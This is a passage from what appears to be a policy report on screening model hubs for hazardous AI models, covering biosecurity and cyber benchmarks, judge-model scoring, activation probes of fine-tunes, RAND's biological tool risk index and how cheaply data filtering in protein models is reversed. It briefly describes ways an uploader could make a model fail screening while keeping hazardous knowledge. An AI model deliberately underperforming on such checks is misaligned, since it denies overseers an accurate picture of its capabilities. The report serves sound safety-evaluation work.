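The best-known quiz on hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. Researchers often use it to measure unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to lose chosen knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. A program can mark the answers, so the quiz costs little to run.

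Models can answer many of the questions from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the options from the biology section without the questions, and all three chose correctly for 405 of the 1,273, or 32 per cent. Three models guessing independently among four options would all be right on only about 20. The paper removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a corrected version, WMDP-Bio Robust.

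Some of the discarded questions may have been sound. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, points out that a model shown only the options may infer the missing question and then answer it properly. The toolkit therefore flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one.

WMDP is still in use, but strong models now score close together. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.4 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3 for gpt-oss-120b, 83.2 for Qwen3-Coder and 78.1 for Code World Model, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. A high score is poor evidence of danger, since even the worst-case version of gpt-oss performed only about as well as a model below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. A cutoff of 80 per cent would flag gpt-oss and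 probably most of its derivatives.

Newer tests are harder to guess and closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that arise in experiments, and a model must pick out every correct statement from a list. With four to ten statements per question, random guessing succeeds between 1 time in 16 and 1 in 1,024. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on this test. *ABC-Bench* (2026) replaces quiz questions with biological tasks that a model carries out using software tools, and it recommends that a program check the files the model produces. It also recommends collecting precise human scores on the same tasks, which are needed to tell how much a model adds to what people can already do.

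### Written answers marked by another model

A model that recognises a correct answer may be unable to produce one. In the second kind of test, the model writes a short answer and another model, the judge, scores it against a list of criteria.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a quiz. It measures what a model knows (knowledge), how well it resists attempts to get at that knowledge (defence), and how usable its harmful answers are once it complies (harm). The paper tests twelve commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026: four each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three from DeepSeek, and Kimi K3. Each model answered 3,773 four-option questions on biology and chemistry, and 200 open questions. Each also went through 298 conversations in which a simulated attacker made five increasingly insistent requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each conversation and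 open answer out of 100.

For the quiz, Jin and colleagues took the difficulty of each question into account. They modelled the chance of a correct answer as

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5 per cent chance, and a very weak one still has 25 per cent from guessing. On a hub, this would let a screener compare models that had answered different questions, provided the difficulties were already known.

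A model's knowledge score was a poor predictor of its defence score. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but their defence scores were 90 and 60. Much of that gap came from outside the model. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68 per cent of turns. Jin and colleagues attribute these empty replies to a filter on the company's servers and count them as successful defence. In the conversations where it always replied, Claude Opus 4 scored only 69. The defence score is therefore of little use for screening a hub, because downloaded weights come without a server filter and users can remove their refusals.

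The harm scores would be more relevant, but they barely distinguish the models. All twelve scored between 69 and 78. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which got 44 per cent of the chemistry questions right, scored 70 for harm, while GPT-5.5 got 80 per cent right and scored 73. The judge probably failed to detect that the older model's answers were much worse, though they may be almost as useful to an attacker.

A comparison with human experts supports that suspicion. Three specialists marked 50 of the open answers and largely agreed with each other. The judge ranked the answers in a similar order (a correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18 points higher on average. Its scores were a median of 32 points above the experts' on answers they considered safe, but within about 2 points on those they considered unsafe. In a screen, errors like these would mostly cause false alarms. The judge was also biased towards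 models from its own maker, which complicates comparisons between model families.

Only 304 of the 3,773 quiz questions concern specific hazards, and the rest test the general science behind them. Ranking the twelve models on the 304 alone gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.93), so a much shorter quiz might be enough for general-purpose models. Assuming the same for fine-tunes would be risky, because a model trained on virology papers could improve on the hazardous questions while doing no better, or even worse, on the general science ones.

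### Inspecting weights and activations

The third kind of test looks at a model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The tester doesn't have to read dangerous text, and a refusal matters less because it is only the last step of the computation.

A tester can subtract the parent model's weights from the fine-tune's. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds that the main directions in this difference (its top singular vectors) correspond closely to behaviours that the fine-tuning added. The tester can then monitor how strongly the model's activations follow those directions, without seeing the training data. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses activations to detect fine-tunes trained partly on harmful examples. On four model architectures, the method separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly, even when only 1 per cent of the examples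 were harmful. The harm didn't show up in the models' answers until that share passed 7.5 per cent.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, tested activation screening on image-model adapters that people had made and shared, to find those trained to produce child sexual abuse material, which a tester may not legally generate. Their method feeds random noise through the base model with the adapter loaded, averages the activations, and passes the result to a simple classifier trained on adapters of known type. It identified all 126 abusive adapters across three base models. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary adapters for two of the base models and about 4 per cent for the third.

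One base model had only 18 abusive adapters, and catching all 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 15 per cent. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the classes can be separated, and caution against expecting near-perfect detection on a live site. The classifier also learned from known examples. A version for biological weapons would need a collection of language models that experts had already found hazardous, and nobody appears to have one.

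Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, asked whether two models that refuse equally well can still differ internally. They made two copies each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained the other on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test.

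The probe reads the model's internal state at each layer and at four points in its reply. It lists the 20 words that each state most favours, using an estimate of how that layer affects the final output. A language model then counts how many of the 20 name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one case, the probe found the word "phishing" in the internal state of a 4-billion-parameter model that was refusing a request. After Yang and colleagues trained the model on 200 harmful examples, it complied with the same request and used the word.

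The copies with a harmful past generally had more such words, but the difference was small, at most about 0.1 extra words per list of 20, in the 4-billion-parameter model. The pattern didn't hold for every hazard, as the 7-billion-parameter copy with a harmful past had slightly fewer words related to cyberattacks. Copies with a harmful past were also easier to corrupt again. After 200 harmful examples, the 4-billion-parameter copy with a harmful past complied with 45 per cent of requests, compared with 33 per cent for the other copy.

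To validate the probe, people checked 700 of the words and agreed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant to the request. This supports the labelling, but it doesn't show that a model with more of these words is more dangerous. Almost any capable language model has an internal representation of "phishing", including one that could never run a successful phishing campaign.

The method is far from ready for use across a hub. Yang and colleagues compared matched copies whose histories they knew, whereas a screener has a single model with an unknown history. Preparing the probe took about seven hours per model on a high-end graphics processor, so three million models would take some 22 million hours. The 4-billion-parameter model alone yields about 2.5 million words to label before duplicates are removed.

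A more speculative idea is to have a leading AI model read another model's weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested this on very small language models, without letting the model reading the weights run code. OpenAI's Astra flagged, in all ten runs, a model that had been poisoned during its original training. When the poisoning came from later fine-tuning, which is the usual situation on a hub, Astra succeeded in seven. It could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what that model did.

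All these methods detect signs of what a model was trained on, but none measures how well it can perform any task. They would be most useful for a model such as "assistant-v2", whose card has no information about its training data. If an internal test suggested harmful training, the screener could then test the model's ability.

### Finding the best model with few questions

Quizzes are the cheapest of these tests that measure ability, but thousands of questions for each of thousands of models still add up. Kahana and colleagues, who found strong fine-tunes that few people download, also devised a way to find them quickly. Their search works through a family in rounds:

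1. Ask every model the same few questions. If the budget averages 10 questions per model, each gets 6 in this round; if it averages 50, each gets 30.
2. Keep the 100 models with the highest scores and drop the rest.
3. Ask the survivors more questions, again the same for all of them, and drop the weaker half.
4. Repeat, roughly doubling the number of questions each time, until one model remains.

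Giving every model the same questions keeps a mediocre one from ranking higher just because its questions were easier. This made little difference with 10 questions per model but helped with 50. The abrupt cut to 100 models works because most models in a family are far worse than the best, often by more than 10 percentage points, and a few questions are enough to identify them. The search can then use more of its budget to compare models that perform similarly.

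Kahana and colleagues already knew the true rankings from their full tests of 2,500 questions per model. They ran the search 100 times per family. The table shows the average true rank of the model it picked, where 1 is the best.

| Family | Models | Picked at random | 10 questions per model | 50 questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 233.8 | 11.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 318.4 | 15.8 | 3.6 |
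| Mistral-7B | 280 | 144.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 270.8 | 15.4 | 3.0 |

With 50 questions per model, the search chose a model whose average accuracy was within about 1 percentage point of the best available. Full testing required 5.1 million answers, while the search required about 101,000 at 50 questions per model and 20,000 at 10.

### Finding every model above a threshold

A hazard screen, unlike this search, aims to find every hazardous model in a family, if there are any. Suppose 150 models in a family of 650 are hazardous. The cut to 100 would discard at least 50 of them, however accurate the scores were. If none were hazardous, the search would still select a top scorer.

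The screener should therefore replace the ranking with a fixed pass mark, and drop a model only when its score is clearly too low. That takes more questions in the first round. Suppose hazardous models answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and harmless ones 50 per cent:

| Questions | Flag a model with at least | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 correct | 66% | 11% |
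| 30 | 20 correct | 97% | 5% |
| 100 | 66 correct | More than 99.9% | About 0.1% |

A six-question test would miss a third of the hazardous models. A screener could ask every model 30 questions, then ask 70 more only of those that got at least 20 right. Harmless models would then answer about 33 questions on average, fewer than in the 50-question search. In practice, the scores of hazardous and harmless models would probably overlap, so models near the pass mark would need many more questions.

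Giving a fine-tune and its parent the same test allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose the parent gets 60 of 100 virology questions right and the fine-tune gets 75, with 20 new correct answers and 5 new mistakes. If the training had not changed the model's skill, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a result at least this favourable to the fine-tune would occur about once in 500 times. A rule that flagged such results would raise about 200 false alarms across 100,000 harmless fine-tunes, but it could catch a model that had learned a good deal of virology and was still below a pass mark set for the whole hub. The comparison is fair only if neither model refuses to answer.

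### From a score to a real danger

A score can be too low because the model refuses to answer. Jin and colleagues mark an empty or unreadable reply as wrong, so a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. The problem is small on multiple-choice tests. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 per cent of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7 per cent of its chemistry questions, and the other models refused none. A screener with the weights can avoid refusals by reading the probability that the model assigns to each option. This method doesn't work for written answers, so it is better to test those on a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

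Poor test conditions can also hide a model's skill. Some models do better with their system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and others without it, so Kahana and colleagues tested each model both ways and kept the better result for each subject. They also limited multiple-choice replies to 50 tokens (fragments of words), which would cut off a model that reasons at length before answering.

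Test conditions matter even more for hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several governments' AI institutes varied one setting at a time in two hacking tests to see how each affected success. Their baseline allowed ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens. A quiz that ends after one short reply can't measure the persistence that a long attack requires.

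WMDP has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, which would raise their scores. An uploader could also use the public questions to lower a model's score. Researchers have published many unlearning methods along with their effect on WMDP, and one of these could make a model fail the quiz while keeping related knowledge that the questions don't cover. Private questions that change regularly would make both problems less likely, but the screener would have to carry some questions over from each version to the next to keep scores comparable.

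Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. Jin and colleagues also ran a small cybersecurity trial, in which DeepSeek-V3 got all 75 multiple-choice questions right, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo each got 98.7 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, and a test on which it gets nearly every question right can't detect a difference like the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

The best evidence on practical help in biology comes from a trial by Zhang and colleagues, who gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading AI models, while others could use only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for novices without it and 22 per cent for experts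 without it. Models that do well on such tests can therefore help people solve the same kind of problem.

How much a model helps novices is hard to predict from its test scores. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 per cent, but novices using it scored only 25 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best model alone scored 21 per cent and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. On a long virology design task, for which every participant received the key research paper, novices with AI did no better than those without it. The trial involved no laboratory work, where novices would face other obstacles. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and warns against extrapolating from one test or one group of users.

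The trial also can't show whether a higher-scoring model gives more help, because participants could switch between models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how well a set of models' scores on a short quiz agree with the same models' results in either a human trial or an agentic hacking test, in which the model acts on a computer by itself. The cybersecurity trial by Jin and colleagues comes closest, but it had only three models, and its tests with tools measured how well the models resisted harmful requests.

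So no one has yet tested whether short tests can rank models with the hazardous ones near the top. Doing so would take more models than the twelve in *FUSE*, because with twelve, only a correlation above about 0.57 would be statistically significant. With 30 models, 0.36 would be enough. Until then, a high score is a good reason to send a model to an expert, but a low score should only move it down the queue. For cyberattacks, a few short hacking tasks, run in a sealed test environment and scored by a program, would be better than any quiz.

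### Models that won't run

A screener can't score a model that fails to load, and many do. Of the 1,600 fine-tunes that Kahana and colleagues selected, only 1,208 worked. Some lacked part of their weights, and others needed older software. The selection leaned towards popular models, so the failure rate among obscure ones may well be higher.

Other models load but give misleading results. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn starts and ends. A file called a chat template specifies these markers for other software. If the template is missing, the testing software may use the wrong markers. A model that receives questions in an unfamiliar format may ramble or answer almost at random, and its low score will look like a lack of knowledge.

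Adapters cause a further problem if the card names no parent, or names one that is no longer on the hub. The dimensions of the adapter's matrices narrow the search because they must fit the parent's, but every fine-tune of the same base model has the same dimensions, so the screener may have to try several candidates and keep the highest score.

Counting models that don't work properly as harmless would greatly reduce recall. If a quarter of models don't run and hazardous ones fail as often as the rest, a test that catches 90 per cent of the hazardous models it can run will catch only 67.5 per cent overall. Starting with a dozen easy general questions would help distinguish a model that knows no virology from one that isn't working properly. Models that fail should go on a separate list, and someone should repair by hand those with a worrying name, parent or dataset. A failure could be deliberate,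 since an uploader could leave out a template and send it privately to the intended users.

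## Biological AI tools: a triage that has been carried out

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have sorted more than a thousand biological AI tools by their potential for misuse. They call the result the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a refusal test for chat models, credits the Index to Toby Webster and five co-authors and dates it to September 2025. Nobody appears to have screened a whole hub for hazardous capability.

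Researchers disagree about how much these tools add to the danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools highly capable but unlikely to raise real-world risk, and others who expect AI to help would-be makers of biological weapons a great deal. Like a screen, the Index was meant to show which tools most deserve a closer look, and it doesn't settle this disagreement.

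### From 1,131 tools to 13

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides by one of the Index's authors, explains the procedure. The team first defined eight categories. Four cover the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), proteins, small biomolecules, and genomes. Two cover predicting a pathogen's properties and its interactions with a host. The other two cover immune modelling with vaccine design, and the planning, simulation and automation of experiments.

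A literature search produced 890 tools, experts suggested 196 more, and a targeted search added 45. The team then narrowed the list in stages:

| Stage | Tools | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,131 | Fits one of the eight categories |
| Shortlist | 367 | Potential frontier capabilities |
| Assessment | 57 | A "minimal set" with varied tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities |
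| Rated Red | 13 | High composite score |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the first figure as 1,107, a difference too small to matter here.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a composite score. It rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and several of these have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were Amber, meaning they need a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

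Most of these tools are easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 82.5 per cent of the 57 (47 tools) had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5 per cent of the 13 dangerous ones (eight tools) were fully open. The second figure is partly a product of the scoring, because availability counts towards the composite. More tellingly, the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so on the whole the developers of the more worrying tools were no more careful with access than the rest. Some developers do restrict access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which only selected researchers can use.

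The assessors seem to have relied on descriptions and expert judgement without running the tools. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive", and Zakaria lists evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful results) among the urgent next steps. The Index is therefore a screen, and a Red rating flags a tool for closer study. The Index's precision will be unknown until somebody runs the 13 Red-rated tools in a full evaluation.

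Its recall is also unknown, because the team left 310 shortlisted tools unassessed. If these deserved a Red rating as often as the 57 assessed tools did, there would be about 70 more Red tools. This estimate is loose because the team chose the 57 for variety, not at random, but it is a reason not to treat the 13 Red tools as a full count of dangerous tools.

### The planned observatory

An index like this goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

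RAND proposes a continuously updated version of the index, called the Risk Index Observatory. Automated web searches would eventually detect new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field would do a first ranking based on the tools' technical descriptions, and experts would review those ranked highest. Summaries would appear on a public website, but only trusted government users would get the detailed assessments. Developers could also enter a model's characteristics and release plans into a calculator to estimate its risk, though RAND says the estimate will not serve as a safety certificate.

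RAND's page still described the observatory as under development in August 2026, and it does not appear to have launched since. If it works as planned, it will be the kind of staged screen a hub would need, with a low-cost automatic filter reducing the number of tools that scarce experts must review. But the language model will rely on developers' descriptions of their own tools, which is also the main weakness of searching model cards.

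Restricting the detailed results keeps them from attackers, but also from people who could act on them. Hugging Face is a company, so it would presumably need a separate arrangement to learn which of the files it hosts were rated Red.

### How many biological models have safeguards

The research group Epoch AI has counted safeguards on biological AI models twice. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reported that fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 models had any safeguards, counting data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of 3 per cent of 375 tools, which is probably the same finding.

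Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the second, larger count, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and reports documented safeguards for 3.2 per cent. This overstates the share for biological models, because the database includes the leading general-purpose language models, which account for over half of the models with safeguards. Among the rest, the share is 1.4 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with 17 biological models with safeguards out of some 1,170. Of those 17, about eleven had safety training after the main training and six had filtered training data. The percentages also suggest that only about nine biological models came with a report of any test for a risky ability.

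A screener could learn from how Epoch AI built the database. Its searches returned roughly 34,000 papers. A small language model classified each one as "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" based on its title and abstract. The researchers kept the "Maybe" papers because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an irrelevant one. They then filtered the remaining papers again using the full text, and used another language model to extract the details. They had to exclude about 165 papers that were behind paywalls.

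People then checked every entry that reported a safeguard, but they fully reviewed only 72 models by hand. They would have caught most of the safeguards that the language model had wrongly reported but few of those it had missed, so the true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat above 3.2 per cent.

A missing safeguard is also poor evidence of danger, because a model that only checks the quality of sequencing data, for example, hardly needs one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, focuses on tools that contribute to design, engineering or experimental planning, and largely sets aside those for tasks such as benign classification and quality control.

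### Tests for models that don't use words

The tests that work on chatbots don't work on most of these models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* notes that tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, don't interact in human language. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* says that the field lacks basic measurements of what biological models can do, while general-purpose AI has several dedicated tests.

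Testers can instead use biological data for which they already know the answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string with one letter per amino acid. In the simplest test, the tester hides some letters and records the probability p that the model gives to each correct one. The score is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. A model that guesses evenly among the 20 common amino acids scores about 3.0. A score of 1.05 means the model typically gives the right letter a probability of 35 per cent.

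In a second test, the model ranks mutated proteins by how plausible they look, and the tester compares the ranking with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work. In a third, the tester checks whether the model's internal state reveals which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. None of these tests requires the tester to make anything dangerous, and a model can't refuse them.

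Running such tests only on the released model can be misleading, because its developer may have left hazardous data out of the training set, as the developers of the genome model Evo 2 did with viruses of animals and plants. Wei, Siegel and Henderson stress in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that anyone can download Evo 2 and modify it.

Wei, Henderson and colleagues built a framework called BioRiskEval to test how well such filtering works. Scale AI lists its partners on the project as Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The framework adds two procedures to the ordinary tests. In the first, testers fine-tune the model and test it again. In the second, called linear probing, they leave the weights unchanged, record the model's internal numbers for many sequences, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers to a known property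 of the sequences. If the sum predicts the property for new sequences, the model already held the information, even if its normal output didn't show it.

Both procedures revealed abilities that a screener would miss by testing only a model's normal output. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, the paper that introduces BioRiskEval, reports that fine-tuning could rapidly recover excluded knowledge "in some cases", and that simple probes could detect dual-use signals (information with both beneficial and harmful uses) in unaltered models.

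### What filtering removes and fine-tuning restores

Earlier work showed that fine-tuning improved the filtered Evo 2, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, researchers could not tell how much capability the filter had removed or how much fine-tuning had restored. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible by training matched models from scratch. The UK government's AI Security Institute published the study in October with partners at Oxford and elsewhere.

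The researchers trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained one version of each size on the full data and others on data without certain viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 per cent of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the entries.

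Filtering selectively weakened the models on viral proteins. Models of every size got worse at predicting hidden letters in viral protein sequences, while their scores on other proteins hardly changed. The effect on mutation predictions was clear only in the two largest models. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results fell by 0.124 for viral proteins. On the folding test, the same model's score fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 on others.

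Filtering lowered the viral mutation score more for larger models because it removed most of the gain from increasing model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the gain was nearly the same with or without filtering.

The effect behind these averages was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on hidden letters. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the model's mutation predictions had got worse. A filter can therefore look effective overall but barely weaken a model on a particular virus that worries an expert.

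The effect of filtering also didn't last when the researchers trained the filtered models further on the removed proteins. Performance on hidden letters and mutations returned to about the unfiltered level at every model size. Restoring the largest model cost the most, at less than $80 of computing time. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable sequences, but the researchers regard most of the relevant data as public.

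The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Filtering alone is a weak justification if it can be reversed at this price. It may still stop people who lack the skill to retrain a model, and the cost of reversing it rose with model size, so capabilities could be harder to restore in much larger models.

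Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used only one design, which does worse on viral proteins than its rivals. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet converts one into the other for this class of model. The scores can therefore help to decide which models an expert reviews first, but they can't justify calling a model dangerous.

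### Derivatives of a filtered model

A verdict that a filtered biological model is harmless clearly shouldn't extend to a derivative trained on viral data. More surprisingly, training on harmless data can also restore some of the capability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the results for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap.

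Much of this improvement probably reflected general skill at judging mutations, since the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The cause makes little difference to a screener. Under the general rule for inheritance, a fine-tune can inherit a verdict of harmless if its training data had no bearing on the hazard. That condition is harder to judge in biology than it looks, because a company that tunes a filtered model on measurements of industrial enzymes may unintentionally make it better at viruses.

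What fine-tuned models inherit from their base models matters here because many biological AI tools share a base model. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its dataset, about one in five, were fine-tunes of an existing model, and 58 of those started from ESM-2.

The low cost of restoring a filtered model can also help testers. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions when it tested the worst case for gpt-oss. For a protein model with 3 billion parameters, a laboratory with secure computers could restore the filtered capability for the price of a restaurant meal, test the restored model, and apply the resulting rating to the whole model family. Like OpenAI's result, the rating would still be a lower bound on capability.

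Testers could check an individual fine-tune with even less work by giving it and its parent the same viral proteins with some amino acids hidden. If the fine-tune predicted the hidden amino acids much better than its parent, its developer had probably trained it on viruses, whatever training data the model card listed. The check would also flag many vaccine and diagnostic models, so a flag could only justify a closer look. The check works only on models that assign probabilities to sequences. Tools that design small molecules or plan experiments would need different tests, and a screener covering all eight of the Index's categories would have to maintain several.

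### From a thousand papers to three million repositories

The Index is the best available evidence that experts can narrow a large, varied collection of models to a short list, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could do the same for a hub.

The most obvious difference is size. The team assessed 5 per cent of the tools it found, but 5 per cent of the models on the hub in October would be about 160,000. A hub would need far stricter filters than those used for the Index.

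Those filters would also have to find much rarer targets. If the 13 Red ratings are correct, at least 1.1 per cent of the 1,131 tools are hazardous, compared with the 0.01 per cent assumed for the hypothetical hub. A filter with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 51 per cent on the Index's collection and 0.9 per cent on the hub. The team had done much of the screening before it rated any tools, by collecting only those in categories with some bearing on misuse.

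It could do this because almost four-fifths of the tools came from a literature search, and a scientific paper has to explain what a model does, what data it was trained on and how well it performs to pass review. Experts already knew many of the other tools and could name them. Neither a literature search nor expert knowledge would turn up "assistant-v2", the fine-tune with a private dataset and a nearly empty card, and a language model that screens descriptions would have almost nothing to read.

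Undocumented uploads probably outnumber documented ones even within biology. Epoch AI's newer database, which covers roughly a year and a half, includes about 275 models with open weights, or 23 per cent of its total. Hugging Face received some 14,800 scientific models in less than eleven months of 2026, more than fifty times as many, though that figure includes other sciences and presumably many copies.

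Registries also miss some documented models. In a hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) compared two of Epoch AI's databases. The specialised one included several successors of RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool, while the general one included only the original.

A hub could take a list of parent models from the Index. Eight of the Red tools are fully open, so their weights are probably on public sites already. Searching for their derivatives by declared parent and by similarity of weights would be a small job compared with scanning three million repositories. The hub would first need the tools' names. According to Manlangit and colleagues, the Index doesn't publish them, so RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would have to share them in confidence.

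## What screening would cost and who could pay

A well-funded research group could afford the automatic stages of a screen, but the full evaluations at the end could cost hundreds or thousands of times as much. Evaluators rarely itemise their spending, so any estimate has to start from assumed prices. The main assumption here is that renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, costs $2 an hour.

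### Reading the metadata

Laufer and colleagues' collection of metadata and model cards for 1.86 million models takes up about 10 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes without the cards, so it fits on a laptop. They retrieved the hub's model lists, which return up to 1,000 models per request, and then requested each card separately. Doing the same for October's 3.19 million repositories would take about 3,200 requests for the lists and 3.19 million for the cards, or a little over a week at an assumed five requests a second. At that rate, keeping up with 2,500 new models would take less than ten minutes a day.

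Having a language model read every card would also be affordable. About two-thirds of models have a card, and these average about 3,600 characters. At four characters per token, the cards on a hub of October's size would total roughly 1.9 billion tokens. Reading them all would cost about $1,900 at an assumed $1 per million tokens.

### A short test for every language model

If the hub has 500,000 language models worth testing, with 8 billion parameters on average, and each needs five minutes on one GPU, the tests would take about 41,700 GPU-hours and cost about $83,000. At 16 bits per weight, the average model is 16 gigabytes, so the tester would also have to move 8 petabytes (8 million gigabytes), which would take 74 days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

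| Change to the assumptions | GPU cost | Data to move |
|---|---|---|
| None | $83,000 | 8 PB |
| Half the models are copies that can inherit a rating | $42,000 | 4 PB |
| 30 billion parameters on average, with time in proportion | $313,000 | 30 PB |
| 30 minutes per model | $500,000 | 8 PB |
| 1 million models, 30 minutes each, $4 an hour | $2 million | 16 PB |

Transferring the models could cost more than the computing. If data leaving the hub cost 5 cents per gigabyte, transferring 8 petabytes would cost $400,000. An outside tester would also need the hub's permission to download so much so quickly. There is a precedent. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, announced in August that Hugging Face had exempted it from the usual rate limits and raised its storage to nearly 2 petabytes. Screening the whole hub would move four times that amount. Hugging Face could avoid most of the transfer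 by testing models close to where it stores them.

Screening new uploads would add little to the cost. If the same share of them are language models, about 390 a day would need the test, which would cost about $24,000 a year.

People would cost more than GPUs even at this stage. Three engineers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year. They would also have to deal with broken models. About a quarter of the fine-tunes that Kahana and colleagues selected didn't work, and the same share here would be some 125,000 models. Spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 21,000 hours, or about twelve working years, so the engineers could repair only the most suspicious ones.

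### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face has already tested models on a large scale. Its Open LLM Leaderboard, now archived, ranked language models by their scores on standard benchmarks, and the company's evaluation team puts the total at over 11,000 models since 2023. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) reports that the tests ran on idle GPUs in the company's own cluster. The computing therefore cost the company less than the market price, though it still used electricity and staff time.

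The leaderboard's records make it possible to check the five-minute assumption. A copy of the results table on Hugging Face lists the carbon dioxide emitted by each test. Hugging Face didn't measure these emissions. It calculated them from the test's duration, using a formula given in Hugging Face's *C02 calculation*:

CO₂ (kg) = hours × 5.6 kW × 0.2698 kg per kWh

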